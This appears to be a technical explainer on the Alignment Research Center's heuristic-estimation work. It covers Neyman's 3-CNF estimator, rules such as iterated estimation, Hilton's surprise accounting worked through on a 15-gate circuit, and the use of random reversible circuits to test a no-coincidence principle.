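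Estimates outside the permitted range can still be useful. Neyman considers all 3-CNF formulas that have the same variables in the same places and differ only in their negations. Their average acceptance probability is (7/8)^k, which serves as a first guess for any one of them. For each variable, Neyman then averages the acceptance probability over the formulas that negate that variable in the same places as the formula of interest. Subtracting the first guess from this average gives a correction, and the final estimate is the first guess plus the corrections for all the variables.

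For (x1 OR x2 OR x3) AND (x1 OR x2 OR x4), the first guess is 49/64. The variables x1 and x2 each have the same sign in both clauses, which makes the clauses tend to be true together, so each variable raises the estimate by 1/64. x3 and x4 appear only once and change nothing. The estimate is therefore 51/64, and the true value is 52/64. Neyman tested the method on 10,000 random formulas with ten variables and five clauses, and it explained 78% of the variance in their acceptance probabilities. These formulas are small enough to solve by brute force, so the result is only weak evidence about large ones, but the method uses only facts about a formula's structure. G_lin returns the same estimate if it is given proofs of the averages involved.

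A more serious problem with G_lin is that when many sets of values satisfy the proven inequalities, linear programming picks one of them arbitrarily. Neyman considers taking the centre of all the permitted values instead. For three circuits about which nothing is known, this gives a reasonable estimate of 1/2 each. Now suppose we add the AND of the three circuits, along with the inequalities that relate its acceptance probability to theirs. These inequalities hold for any three circuits, so they provide no information about these ones, but the estimate for each of the three rises to 14/25. This clearly violates the rule about irrelevant arguments, although nobody has managed to define "irrelevant".

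### Unpredictable errors

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from Bayesian reasoning, in which someone who expects new evidence to raise their estimate should raise it now.

One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Without any arguments, a reasonable estimate is 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. A calculation showing that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and another showing that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. After all 20 calculations, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

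The simpler of their two formal versions is called iterated estimation. If Π′ is a subset of the arguments in Π, it requires

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Here the outer G treats the inner G as a program whose output it has to estimate. Suppose the outer G has received only the calculation for √101 and has to estimate what G would return after also receiving the calculation for √102. Its answer should be 90.5, its current estimate for the sum. The expression it is estimating contains the second calculation, but the outer G must not carry that calculation out.

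The other version, error orthogonality, requires that no estimate based on the same arguments, or fewer, should help to predict the error. Formally, for any subsets Π1 and Π2 of Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π1) | Π2) = 0.

Let Y be the sum of the digits and X the digit for √101. If Π contains the calculation of X, the estimate for Y already accounts for X, so X doesn't help predict the remaining error. But if Π is empty, the estimate for Y is 90, and the error tends to be positive when X is large. Someone who knew X could improve the estimate by adding X − 4.5. The rule excludes this second comparison because it uses an argument that the estimate for Y did not use.

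Christiano and colleagues see two difficulties with these rules. First, an estimator might satisfy them with a trick. It could check whether the quantity to be estimated has the form G(Y | Π) and, if so, return G(Y | Π′) without further reasoning. They don't know whether this trick is compatible with linearity and respect for proofs. If it is, the new rules do little to narrow the search for a good estimator. Second, even the simplest equation these rules provide includes the estimator's own code, so it gives little guidance to someone who has yet to write that code and wants to know what it should return for a simple circuit.

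To avoid self-reference, they also tried requiring that the errors average to zero over a specified collection of similar problems and be uncorrelated with certain easily computed quantities. This resembles Neyman's method for 3-CNF formulas and has similar difficulties. For one estimation problem, they prove that finding a linear estimator with this property is #P-hard. For the permanent of a matrix, which is calculated like the determinant but without the minus signs, they found an estimator with the property, but it sometimes returned a negative number for a matrix whose entries were all positive. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed.

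### Axioms for approximate probabilities

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning*, also write down rules for acceptance probabilities, but for a different purpose. They want to know how little a formal system must assume in order to prove standard results about randomised algorithms. Their system, APX₁, has a symbol P for a function that takes a circuit and a permitted error δ, and returns an approximate acceptance probability. Four axioms govern it:

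- The value of P is always a rational number between 0 and 1.
- P is exactly right for circuits that ignore their inputs and always return the same bit.
- The values of P for the same circuit at two different precisions differ by at most about the sum of the two permitted errors.
- The value for a circuit differs by at most about 2δ from the average of the values that result from fixing its last input bit to 0 and to 1.

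The first axiom is 0-1 boundedness, and the last is linearity with some error allowed. Chen and colleagues prove that, for ordinary finite circuits, the functions that satisfy all four axioms are exactly those that approximate every acceptance probability to within the permitted error. This holds because fixing the input bits one at a time eventually leaves only constant circuits, for which P is exact. Each step adds a small error, but working at a finer precision makes these errors as small as necessary, and the third axiom transfers the result back to the original precision.

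Comparing the two sets of rules shows that the axiom about constant circuits matters a great deal. If Neyman's estimator had to be exactly linear and right on every complete input, it would have to return the true acceptance probability of every circuit, and the arguments would make no difference. A heuristic estimator can be fast only if it is allowed to be wrong, or at least undecided, about some things that are easy to check.

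Neyman's proof also depends on how much error the estimator is permitted. For a formula with 100 clauses, the average output of D is about 0.0000016, so an estimator with a permitted error of 0.01 could return 0 for D, and the proof would not work. Ordinary sampling can estimate averages to within 0.01 with high probability. Whether a deterministic algorithm could do so in polynomial time is an open question, and Chen and colleagues ask whether there is one that a system limited to polynomial-time reasoning could prove correct. However, an estimator permitted errors this large can't reliably distinguish very small probabilities from zero.

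APX₁ has a much stricter rule for independence than a heuristic estimator does. It allows multiplying two averages, up to a small error, when the quantities depend on separate parts of the random input, whereas the presumption of independence allows this whenever nobody has pointed out a connection. APX₁ also cannot directly express the probability of an event that depends on another probability if the two share inputs, and P cannot be applied to circuits that use P. Iterated estimation needs nested probabilities of this kind because it applies the estimator to its own output. Most importantly, P does not take arguments about the circuit as input, so its value carries no information about why the circuit behaves as it does.

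### What is still missing

By 2024 nobody had found an estimator that satisfied all the rules Christiano and colleagues had hoped for, and Neyman was not convinced they were the right rules. ARC has since shifted its attention from such rules to comparing estimators with sampling.

G_lin satisfies linearity and respect for proofs, but it does not presume independence. With no arguments, it returns 0 for every circuit. If it receives proofs that two unrelated circuits each return 1 half of the time, it still returns 0 for their AND, because none of the proofs is about that circuit. Mean propagation returns the natural guess, 1/4, but it isn't linear and can't use proofs.

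## Measuring an explanation in bits: surprise accounting

Rules such as linearity test whether an estimator's outputs fit together. They don't show which of two explanations of the same circuit is better, or when an explanation is complete. In 2024 Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, proposed a score for this purpose, surprise accounting. It measures an explanation in bits, and lower is better:

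total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation

The surprise of an event with probability p is log2(1/p) bits, so one fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit and ten heads in a row have 10. Surprise accounting adds two terms, both in bits. The first reflects how many things had to be true of the circuit, for no further reason, for the explanation to fit it. The second reflects how unlikely the phenomenon still is for someone who accepts the explanation. Adding detail to the explanation usually increases the first term, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the second by more.

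### A circuit that always returns TRUE

Hilton's example is a circuit with eight input bits and 15 AND and OR gates. Its upper half is a tree in which four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine the results, and one gate combines those. The lower half is a tree of the same shape on the same inputs, and a final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. Any connection into a gate may contain a NOT. The gates and NOTs look haphazard, but the circuit returns TRUE (1) on all 256 possible inputs.

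Without an explanation, we treat each output as a fair coin toss, so 256 identical outputs have a surprise of 256 bits. A brute-force proof would also have to check 256 cases.

The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could equally have been an AND. An OR of two unrelated values is TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log2(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits.

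The NOTs also follow a pattern. Each connection in the upper half has a counterpart in the lower half, making 15 pairs, counting the two connections into the final gate as one. In each of the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT. In each of the other seven, either both have one or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair. The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the estimated probability of TRUE to 0.78125, because an OR returns FALSE only when both of its inputs are FALSE.

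Finally, wherever the upper half has an AND, the lower half has an OR, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits to the explanation. The lower half is then the negation of the upper half by De Morgan's laws, which turn the negation of an AND into an OR of negations. The OR of a value and its negation is always TRUE, so no surprise remains.

| explanation | surprise of the explanation | surprise given the explanation | total |
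|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| final OR and NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| final OR, NOT pattern and gate types | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Almost all of the benefit comes from combining the two patterns. The pattern of NOTs alone adds 15 bits to the explanation and saves only 15.08. Including only the gate types would raise the total by 7 bits to 114.25, because opposite gate types do not make the halves disagree when the NOTs are in random places.

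### Why the correlation halves at each gate

Hilton states the correlations behind the figure of 0.78125 but leaves the derivation as an exercise. Write TRUE as +1 and FALSE as −1, and let a and b be the two values that enter a gate in the upper half, after any NOTs. Then

a AND b = (a + b + ab − 1)/2, and a OR b = (a + b − ab + 1)/2.

Both have the form (a + b + s(ab − 1))/2, where s is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. The matching gate in the lower half has inputs a′ and b′ and its own sign s′. We haven't yet noticed a pattern in the gate types, so we presume that s and s′ are independent and each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Every value then has mean 0 and square 1, so the correlation between two values is the average of their product.

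Multiplying the expressions for the two gates gives several terms that contain s, s′ or ss′, all of which average to 0. What remains is

¼ (E[aa′] + E[ab′] + E[ba′] + E[bb′]).

The two middle terms are 0 because a and b′ depend on different input bits, and so do b and a′. The other two both equal ρ, the correlation between matching inputs. The correlation between the gates is therefore ρ/2.

Each pair of matching connections from the inputs carries the same bit, with a NOT on exactly one of the two, so their correlation ρ starts at −1. In later pairs, a NOT on both connections leaves their product unchanged. The correlation is −0.5 after the first layer of gates, −0.25 after the second and −0.125 after the third. The final OR returns FALSE only when both inputs are −1, which has probability (1 + ρ)/4 = 0.21875, so it returns TRUE with probability 0.78125.

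Hilton's informal explanation for the halving is that two matching gates preserve the anticorrelation if their types differ and eliminate it if their types are the same. This is exactly right only in the first layer, where the average product is −1 for different types and 0 for the same type. In the second layer, the corresponding values are −0.5625 and +0.0625, but their mean of −0.25 is still half the first layer's mean of −0.5.

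### Where the 23 bits come from

Hilton drew the upper half at random, choosing AND or OR for each of its seven gates and NOT or no NOT for each of its 14 connections. He then used its negation as the lower half and joined the two with an OR. A randomly drawn lower half would have been this negation with probability 2^−21. The two connections into the final gate also have to match each other, and the final gate has to be an OR, which adds 2 bits. The construction therefore used 23 bits of selection, the same as the total surprise of the best explanation in the table.

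A complete description of the circuit takes 45 bits, one for each of its 15 gates and 30 connections. The explanation determines 23 of these bits and leaves the other 22 free, so it applies equally well to about 4.2 million circuits.

The Alignment Research Center argues that when total surprise matches the amount of optimisation that produced a phenomenon, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. If someone found an explanation with a total surprise of only 10 bits, circuits with the property should turn up about once in every thousand random draws. A designer who used 23 bits of selection to get one would have used 13 more than necessary.

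Hilton allows that his construction may have been accidentally redundant, and a short calculation shows that it was. For the final OR to return TRUE, at least one of the two halves must be TRUE, but matching gates need not be of opposite types to ensure this. Where at least one gate of a pair must be TRUE, any combination works except two ANDs, and where a pair of NOTs reverses the requirement, any combination works except two ORs. Noticing that a pair avoids one combination out of four takes log2(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, while noticing that its gates are of opposite types takes 1 bit. Using this weaker condition for all seven pairs lowers the total from 23 bits to about 18.9, and the explanation is still a proof.

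Constant output is also far more common in circuits of this layout than either figure suggests. Let t be the probability that, for every input, at least one of two random matching subtrees returns TRUE. If both subtrees end in an OR, only one of their two pairs of inputs needs this property. If one ends in an AND and the other in an OR, both pairs need it, and if both end in an AND, the property never holds. Each layer therefore changes t to (2t + t²)/4. Starting from 1/2 for a pair of connections from the same input bit, t falls to 0.313, 0.181 and 0.098 over the three layers. The final gate is an OR half of the time, so about 4.9% of these random circuits always return TRUE. Hilton could have found one by drawing about 20 circuits, which is only 4.3 bits of selection.

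The 23 bits therefore measure how rare it is for one half to be the exact negation of the other, not how rare a constant output is. The 256 bits in the first row overstate the rarity much more, because that figure comes from counting each output as a separate coin toss, even though 45 bits determine all of them.

A useless explanation can also get the best score. The claim that this circuit is one of the 4.9% that always return TRUE takes 4.3 bits to state and leaves no surprise, but it only restates the phenomenon, and checking it requires the whole truth table. The score needs a restriction on what counts as an explanation, which its definition does not include.

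### How the wording of the phenomenon changes the score

Suppose instead that the two halves of a circuit are unrelated, each half is TRUE on about half of the inputs, and the final gate is an OR. This circuit returns TRUE on about three quarters of its inputs. Noting that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit. If we then treat the outputs as independent, the number of TRUE outputs will be within 7 of the expected 192 with probability 0.72, so less than half a bit of surprise remains for any further explanation to remove.

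The same effect appears if we keep Hilton's circuit but make a weaker statement about it. The table gives the total surprise for three true statements, again treating the outputs as independent until the explanation is complete. The second is equivalent to saying that the circuit returns TRUE on at least 99% of its inputs.

| phenomenon | no explanation | final OR | OR and NOTs | all patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
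| TRUE on all 256 inputs | 256 | 107.25 | 107.17 | 23 |
| TRUE on at least 254 inputs | 241.0 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 23 |
| TRUE on more than half of the inputs | 1.1 | 1.0 | 16.0 | 23 |

The full explanation is true in every row, but for the last statement it takes 22 more bits than the remark that the final gate is an OR. Surprise accounting only compares explanations of a statement that somebody has already chosen, so it can't be used to choose what to explain about a circuit.

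If someone chooses the statement after looking at the circuit, the bits used to select it have to count against the surprise. Ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 possible statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten should be true, so finding a true one is not surprising.

ARC took account of this in a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), a critique by a former ARC researcher. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single explanation of roughly the same size that helps answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to pick out may need n more bits of advice.

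### Proofs, model selection and description length

The Alignment Research Center compares the two terms of the score to the length of a proof and the tightness of the bound it establishes, drawing on *Compact Proofs of Model Performance* (2024) by Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues. Gross and colleagues trained a small transformer to high accuracy on an algorithmic task and wrote several proofs, each giving a lower bound on its accuracy. The longest proof checks every input and gives the tightest bound, while the shortest establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Between these extremes, proofs that use more of the network's structure give a tighter bound for the same length.

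A proof's length and the tightness of its bound have different units, so it is unclear how much extra length a tighter bound justifies. Surprise accounting measures both of its terms in bits, so they can be added. A fact can also lower the total surprise without proving anything about the output. For example, knowing only that the final gate is an OR doesn't prove that the circuit ever returns TRUE, but it lowers the total by 149 bits.

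A proof must also bound the worst case for every way the parts of a network might interact, which makes the bound looser. Wu's heuristic explanation of the same transformer estimates the effects of these interactions instead. According to ARC, its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

Statisticians use similar scores to choose between models. The Bayesian information criterion measures how badly a model fits the data and adds a penalty for each free parameter. In bits, the penalty is half the base-2 logarithm of the number of data points, which would be 4 bits per parameter for 256 outputs. The parameters in Hilton's explanation are answers to yes-or-no questions, so each adds 1 bit.

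The minimum description length principle is closer still, since it selects the model that minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model. But Hilton points out that applying it to the 256 outputs would select a much simpler circuit, such as x1 OR NOT x1, which always returns TRUE. That circuit summarises the outputs perfectly but does not explain why the original circuit produces them. Surprise accounting keeps the original circuit, because the aim is to explain that circuit's behaviour.

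This also suggests that a lookup table may be an adequate explanation of a network that has memorised a list of unrelated facts, provided that nobody can find an explanation with lower total surprise. The best explanation does not have to be a proof, either. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, ARC would not expect to do better than treating the output as random.

### The dispute over priors

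Every number in the first column of Hilton's accounts depends on what could have been true instead. Noticing an OR gate takes 1 bit only if the gate had to be either AND or OR, with equal probability, although 16 two-input gates are possible. The explanation also has to specify which of 15 gates it is about, and this takes another 3.9 bits.

Hilton agrees that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. His figures assume a reference class of circuits in which each gate is an AND or an OR with equal probability, and each connection has a NOT with probability 1/2. Readers have suggested using a single bit to specify that the whole circuit contains only AND and OR gates. More generally, any scheme for writing explanations in bits is equivalent to a prior over circuits, so changing the scheme would still leave a choice of prior to disagree about.

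For Hilton's circuit, the choice of prior affects the scores but not which explanation scores best. Suppose each gate could be any of the 16 types, with NOTs counted as part of the gate. Each of the seven lower gates then has to be the one type out of 16 that makes the lower half the negation of the upper half, which contributes 4 bits of surprise per gate. The final gate can be an OR or an OR with both inputs negated, which adds 3 bits. The total for the full explanation rises from 23 to 31 bits, and the total for the explanation that mentions only the final gate rises from 107.25 to 109.25. The amount of selection in the construction is also 31 bits by this measure, so it still matches the total for the full explanation. But the match depends on using the same reference class for both, and a trained network has no obvious reference class.

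There is a related disagreement about how to count free parameters. Hilton described the surprise of an explanation as the number of times it "just worked out for no apparent reason". A reader objected that it would be clearer to count the facts that must hold of the circuit for the explanation to describe it. Hilton agreed for this example, but he had chosen his wording to avoid counting the same fact twice. If an explanation already determines the output of part of the circuit, checking that output in a particular case should not add to the surprise.

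Hilton wants the final theory to allow explanations that use different reference classes, combine several of them, or rely on a subjective judgement that does not correspond to a precise prior. He said in 2024 that ARC was preparing a paper on these questions, although it would leave the central one unresolved. The paper does not seem to have appeared. ARC's list of recent posts does not include it, and ARC's later paper proposing the principle of unpredictable errors is about a different problem.

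A commenter on *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* speculates that the prior could be an exponential family of distributions over circuits, where the logarithm of a circuit's probability is a weighted sum of chosen features, which might include the number of OR gates. The commenter also notes that a statement can be true for any of several reasons, and that a Bayesian calculation would average over all of them. For Hilton's layout, adding up all the ways to get a constant output gives the 4.3 bits calculated above. That is the right measure of how surprising the behaviour is, but it doesn't show why this particular circuit has a constant output.

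Matolcsi reports that ARC had no formal language for heuristic arguments and no formal definition of simplicity, and that it had postponed creating the language. Without these, the bits in an explanation can't be counted precisely outside toy circuits. For example, Jacobi's four-square theorem gives the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum of four squares. Matolcsi was not convinced that the theorem's simplest explanation is as simple as the theorem itself, and ARC's researchers had no agreed way to settle the question.

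More recently, the Alignment Research Center has come to think that compression may be the best way to communicate structure. It draws on sophistication, among other ideas. An object's sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the object looks like a random member. For Hilton's circuit, the natural set contains all circuits of this layout whose lower half negates the upper half and whose final gate is an OR with matching connections. A short program can specify this set, and another 22 random-looking bits identify the circuit within it. This approach separates structure from noise without a list of yes-or-no questions, but the program's length still depends on the programming language.

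### Phenomena observed only in samples

In Hilton's example, someone has already run the circuit on every input and knows that it always returns TRUE. A developer who wants to show that a model never does something dangerous doesn't yet know whether this is true.

Hilton proposes using sampling to choose the statement to explain, then using the explanation to draw a stronger conclusion than sampling can support. About three million random runs without a failure would give good evidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. The developer would then look for the explanation of this fact with the lowest total surprise and use it to estimate the probability of failure. In the circuit example, sampling might show only that the output is TRUE on at least 99% of inputs. The 23-bit explanation is still the best in the table for this weaker fact, and it implies that the output is always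 TRUE.

This requires the best explanation of the common behaviour to cover the rare cases too. In Hilton's circuit it does, because the same pattern of gates determines every output. But if a network has a separate mechanism that acts on only a few inputs, an explanation could account for nearly all of the behaviour without mentioning that mechanism. Adding it would increase the surprise of the explanation and barely reduce the surprise of the samples.

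Hilton's second suggestion addresses this problem. The developer would first find an explanation for the model's average loss, which should encourage a detailed account of its general behaviour. They would then adjust the explanation using an objective that concentrates on the rare inputs of interest. This would add only the bits needed to describe the adjustment, given the general explanation. Hilton gave no worked example of the adjustment, and said that ARC was also considering objectives for rare events other than surprise accounting.

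### Extending the score to covariance propagation

The argument given to covariance propagation is a list of the pairs of gates to track, so a natural way to choose the list is to minimise total surprise. This requires the estimator to return a probability distribution, because an estimated average doesn't by itself determine how surprising an observed value is. Covariance propagation already assumes that the gates' values are jointly Gaussian, so it provides a distribution. It is less clear how many bits the list itself should add to the total surprise.

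The simplest measure is description length. Christiano and colleagues suggested counting the pairs on the list, though they found problems with this. The earlier circuit (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3) shows one difficulty. A list of three pairs corrects the estimate from 1/16 to 1/8, which reduces the surprise of the outputs over the eight possible inputs from 4.65 bits to 4.35. At 1 bit per pair, the list adds 3 bits but reduces the surprise by only 0.30, so the total is lower with the wrong estimate.

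The correct estimate would have the lower total if we scored the circuit on more than about 80 random runs, because it saves bits on every run, while the list takes a fixed number of bits to write down. But the eight inputs already cover everything the circuit can do, so we have no natural reason to score 80 runs instead of eight. A computation with real-valued inputs has no complete table to score.

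Another measure is information gain, the average of log2(p/q) over the circuit's inputs. Here p is the probability the estimator assigns to the gates' values with the list, and q is the probability it assigns without the list. On Hilton's circuit, information gain agrees with description length. A pair of matching gates has four equally likely combinations of types, and learning that the types differ leaves two, so the gain is 1 bit.

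On the three-bit circuit, the two measures give different results. Tracking the covariance of the inner gates, A and B, gives an information gain of about 0.085 bits per input, but saves only 0.038 bits per input on the output. More runs don't help if the bits the explanation adds and the bits it saves both increase with each run. This problem is general. The output is a function of A and B, so a correct description of the two gates can't provide more information about the output than about the gates themselves, and by this measure it never saves more bits than it adds. Hilton's explanation avoids this because the gate types are fixed, so its own bits are counted once, while the savings add up over 256 inputs.

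Neither measure counts information already in the estimator, either. A programmer could build in an option to run the circuit on every input, then turn that option on with a 1-bit argument. The total surprise for Hilton's circuit would then be 1 bit. In a less obvious case, a single switch between mean and covariance propagation could replace a long list that tracks every pair.

Counting the estimator's computing time would expose both tricks, because a switch and a list that lead to the same calculation take the same amount of work. But computing time and surprise have different units, so we would again have to decide how to weigh one against the other, as with the length and tightness of a proof.

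ARC now uses surprise accounting mainly to judge whether it has fully understood a model. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small recurrent networks and transformers, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, that perform algorithmic tasks. ARC treats an explanation of one of these models as a mechanistic estimate of the model's loss, and in practice judges the estimate by its mean squared error.

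## Which random circuits can serve as a test

In Hilton's layout, about one in 20 random circuits always returns TRUE, so a constant output needs little explanation. To test whether very surprising behaviour always has an explanation, we need random circuits that almost never show the behaviour.

The Alignment Research Center tried three combinations of circuits and a property. For each, it asked whether there is a suitable verifier, a polynomial-time algorithm that reads a circuit and an advice string π. For every circuit with the property, some π of polynomial length must make the verifier accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no π may make it accept.

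### Circuits that always return 1

ARC's first attempt used circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the property was that the circuit returns 1 on every input. A random function on n bits has this property with probability 2^(−2^n), but many random circuits behave nothing like random functions.

Machta, DeDeo and colleagues (2011), in *Parallel Complexity of Random Boolean Circuits*, studied circuits with layers of equal width, where each gate reads two random values from the layer before. A gate is an OR with probability p and an AND otherwise. If a fraction τ of one layer's values are 1, an OR in the next layer returns 1 with probability 2τ − τ², and an AND with probability τ². The expected fraction of 1s in the next layer is therefore

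p(2τ − τ²) + (1 − p)τ² = τ + (2p − 1)(τ − τ²).

If p is above 1/2, this fraction rises at every layer. For p = 0.6 and a first layer that is half 1s, the fraction reaches 0.89 after ten layers and 0.987 after 20. In a circuit 1,000 gates wide, the expected number of 0s falls below one after 32 layers. Once a layer contains only 1s, so does every later layer. If p is below 1/2, the layers fill with 0s instead. If p is exactly 1/2, the expected fraction stays the same, but random fluctuations carry the actual fraction to 0 or 1 after about 1,400 layers at this width.

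Wu cites this work as evidence that deep random circuits usually compute constant functions. However, the calculation covers only one input at a time, and none of these circuits is exactly constant. Because they contain no NOT gates, they always return 0 when every input bit is 0 and 1 when every input bit is 1.

Adding random NOTs removes this exception. Suppose that each connection has a NOT with probability 1/2, and run the same circuit on two different inputs. Let d be the fraction of values in a layer that differ between the two runs. An AND gate returns 1 with probability 1/4 in each run, and returns 1 in both runs with probability ((1 − d)/2)². Its outputs in the two runs therefore differ with probability d − d²/2, and the same is true of an OR gate. So d tends to shrink from layer to layer. If it reaches 0, the runs agree at every later gate. In a circuit of fixed width that is deep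 enough, this almost certainly happens for every pair of inputs, so the circuit computes a constant function.

*Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* (Mozeika, Li and Saad, 2020) found a similar collapse in random neural networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0. When the layers are infinitely wide, the internal values for different inputs become more alike with depth, and in the limit of infinite depth the output has the same sign for every input.

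Larger gates do not necessarily help. Machta and colleagues show that with equal numbers of three-input ANDs and ORs, about half of each layer's values remain 1 for a number of layers exponential in the width. But a gate deep in the circuit still returns the same value on almost every input. Without NOTs, changing some input bits from 0 to 1 can only change gates from 0 to 1. The fraction of 1s settles at the same value with or without the change, and any small gap between the two fractions shrinks by a quarter at each layer. Since no gate changes from 1 to 0, the fractions can only match if every gate returns the same value in both cases.

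Some gates avoid the collapse. Mozeika and colleagues study circuits of majority gates, which return whichever value most of their inputs have. The first layer reads the input bits, their negations and the constants 0 and 1. As infinitely wide circuits of these gates get deeper, the distribution of the functions they compute approaches uniform over all Boolean functions of the input.

ARC's first attempt fails either way. If more than 1% of random circuits always return 1, no verifier can exist, because it would have to accept all of them while rejecting 99% of random circuits. If random circuits behave like random functions, a verifier can run the circuit on 100 random inputs and accept if every output is 1. A circuit that always returns 1 will pass, and a random function will pass with probability 2^−100. But this verifier ignores the advice string, so its existence isn't evidence about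 whether explanations exist.

### Circuits that never return all zeros

ARC's second attempt used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property was that no input produces a string of n zeros. A random function should return this string on about one input in 2^n, or about 2^n of its 2^(2n) inputs, so a function that never returned it would be very surprising.

Sampling is no longer useful, because the all-zeros output is too rare. For n = 100, a typical function returns it on about one input in 10^30.

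But the circuits still collapse, which makes the property common. If each of the n output bits is constant, the circuit returns the same string on every input. If each constant is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, that string is all zeros with probability only 2^−n. Almost every random circuit therefore has the property that was supposed to be an outrageous coincidence.

Majority gates might avoid this problem, but the result for them covers only infinitely wide layers and the function computed at a single gate. ARC instead chose gates that cannot lose information.

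### Reversible circuits

A reversible gate has as many output bits as input bits and never gives the same output for two different inputs. For example, the Toffoli gate flips its third bit if the first two are both 1, and applying it twice restores the original bits. ARC uses reversible gates that act on three bits. Each one permutes the eight three-bit strings, so there are 8! = 40,320 of them. Two-bit reversible gates would be too weak, because every circuit built from them computes only XORs of its input bits, possibly with some results flipped (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025, *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*).

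ARC's circuits have 3n wires, each carrying one bit, and n² layers of n gates. Each layer randomly divides the wires into groups of three and passes each group through a gate chosen uniformly at random from the 40,320 reversible three-bit gates. For n = 100, this gives 300 wires, 10,000 layers and a million gates.

Two different inputs to a reversible circuit still differ after every layer, so the circuit cannot become constant. Each output bit is 1 on exactly half of the inputs, so its acceptance probability would be useless as a test. ARC instead considers only inputs that end in n zeros, and asks whether any of their outputs also end in n zeros. Fixing n input bits and ignoring 2n output bits leaves a function from 2n bits to n bits, so this is the same property as in the second attempt.

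Being reversible is not enough for a circuit to behave like a random permutation. A circuit that only negates every bit is reversible, for example, but has a very simple structure. The layers also have to mix the wires together. To see how quickly they do so, let d again be the fraction of values that differ between two runs. If the three bits entering a gate are the same in both runs, so are the three bits leaving it. Otherwise, the random gate sends them to two different random strings. Two three-bit strings can differ in seven ways, and four of these involve any given bit, so each output bit differs with probability 4/7. In wide layers, d therefore becomes about

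(4/7)(1 − (1 − d)³).

The table compares this to the AND/OR circuits that have random NOTs and to circuits of three-input majority gates. It assumes that the layers are very wide and that the two runs initially differ in a tenth of their values. For the majority gates, it also assumes that half the values in each run are 1.

| layers | AND/OR with random NOTs | majority | reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
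| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.136 | 0.155 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 0.319 | 0.436 |
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.453 | 0.499 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.497 | 0.500 |

Majority and reversible circuits quickly make similar inputs look unrelated. If two inputs to a reversible circuit with 300 wires differ in only one bit, the fraction of bits that differ, d, typically reaches about 0.49 within about 14 layers. Two unrelated random strings differ in half of their bits on average.

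### What is proved about random reversible circuits

The calculation above considers only two inputs, and only how many bits differ. Approximate k-wise independence is a stronger standard. It requires that, for any k different inputs chosen before the circuit is drawn at random, the k outputs are distributed almost like k different strings drawn at random. More precisely, the probability of any event involving these outputs may differ by at most ε between the two cases.

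Timothy Gowers, whose no-coincidence principle ARC is trying to formalise, introduced this model of random reversible circuits in 1996. He proved that a number of gates polynomial in k and the number of wires is enough, and later work has reduced that number. In the results below, N is the number of wires (3n in ARC's circuits), and Õ notation omits logarithmic factors.

*Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (He and O'Donnell, 2024) proves that N · Õ(k²) layers are enough for approximate k-wise independence when the wires are arranged in a line and gates act only on neighbouring wires, in a fixed pattern. The preprint was withdrawn because it was merged with a follow-up paper on circuits laid out in two or more dimensions. The combined paper, by Gay and colleagues, contains the same bound.

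Gay and colleagues also prove that √N · Õ(k³) layers are enough if the wires form a square grid. The circuit alternates between mixing the bits within each row and within each column. For a fixed k, neither bound can improve by more than logarithmic factors, because even two outputs cannot be approximately independent until every wire can affect every other. Information moves only a short distance in each layer, so a bit needs a number of layers proportional to N to reach the other end of a line, and proportional to √N to cross a square grid.

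ARC's circuits mix faster because any three wires can meet at a gate. One wire can affect up to three wires after one layer and nine after two, so six layers could be enough for it to reach all 300. *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) proves the closest theorem, for circuits that apply gates one at a time, each to three random wires. About Nk · log(1/ε) gates are enough for k-wise independence to within error ε, ignoring logarithmic factors in N and k. The theorem does not quite apply to ARC's circuits, which have full layers and a larger set of gates.

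These theorems already show that ARC's property is rare for some reversible circuits. Consider the number of inputs ending in n zeros whose outputs also end in n zeros. For a random permutation, its mean and variance are both about 2^n, and pairwise independence with a small enough ε gives almost the same values. By Chebyshev's inequality, the number is then 0 for at most about one circuit in 2^n. Gay and colleagues prove pairwise independence with a small enough error for circuits on a line, at a depth of N up to logarithmic factors. The resulting bound of about 2^(−n) is much weaker than the estimate of about e^(−2^n) that ARC gets by treating the circuit as a random permutation.

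### What is only conjectured

A permutation is pseudorandom if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish it from a truly random permutation by evaluating it on inputs the algorithm chooses. Approximate k-wise independence doesn't establish pseudorandomness for any fixed k, because the algorithm can use more than k inputs. Ruling out every polynomial-time algorithm this way would require k to grow faster than any polynomial, and no circuit of polynomial size has enough random choices for that.

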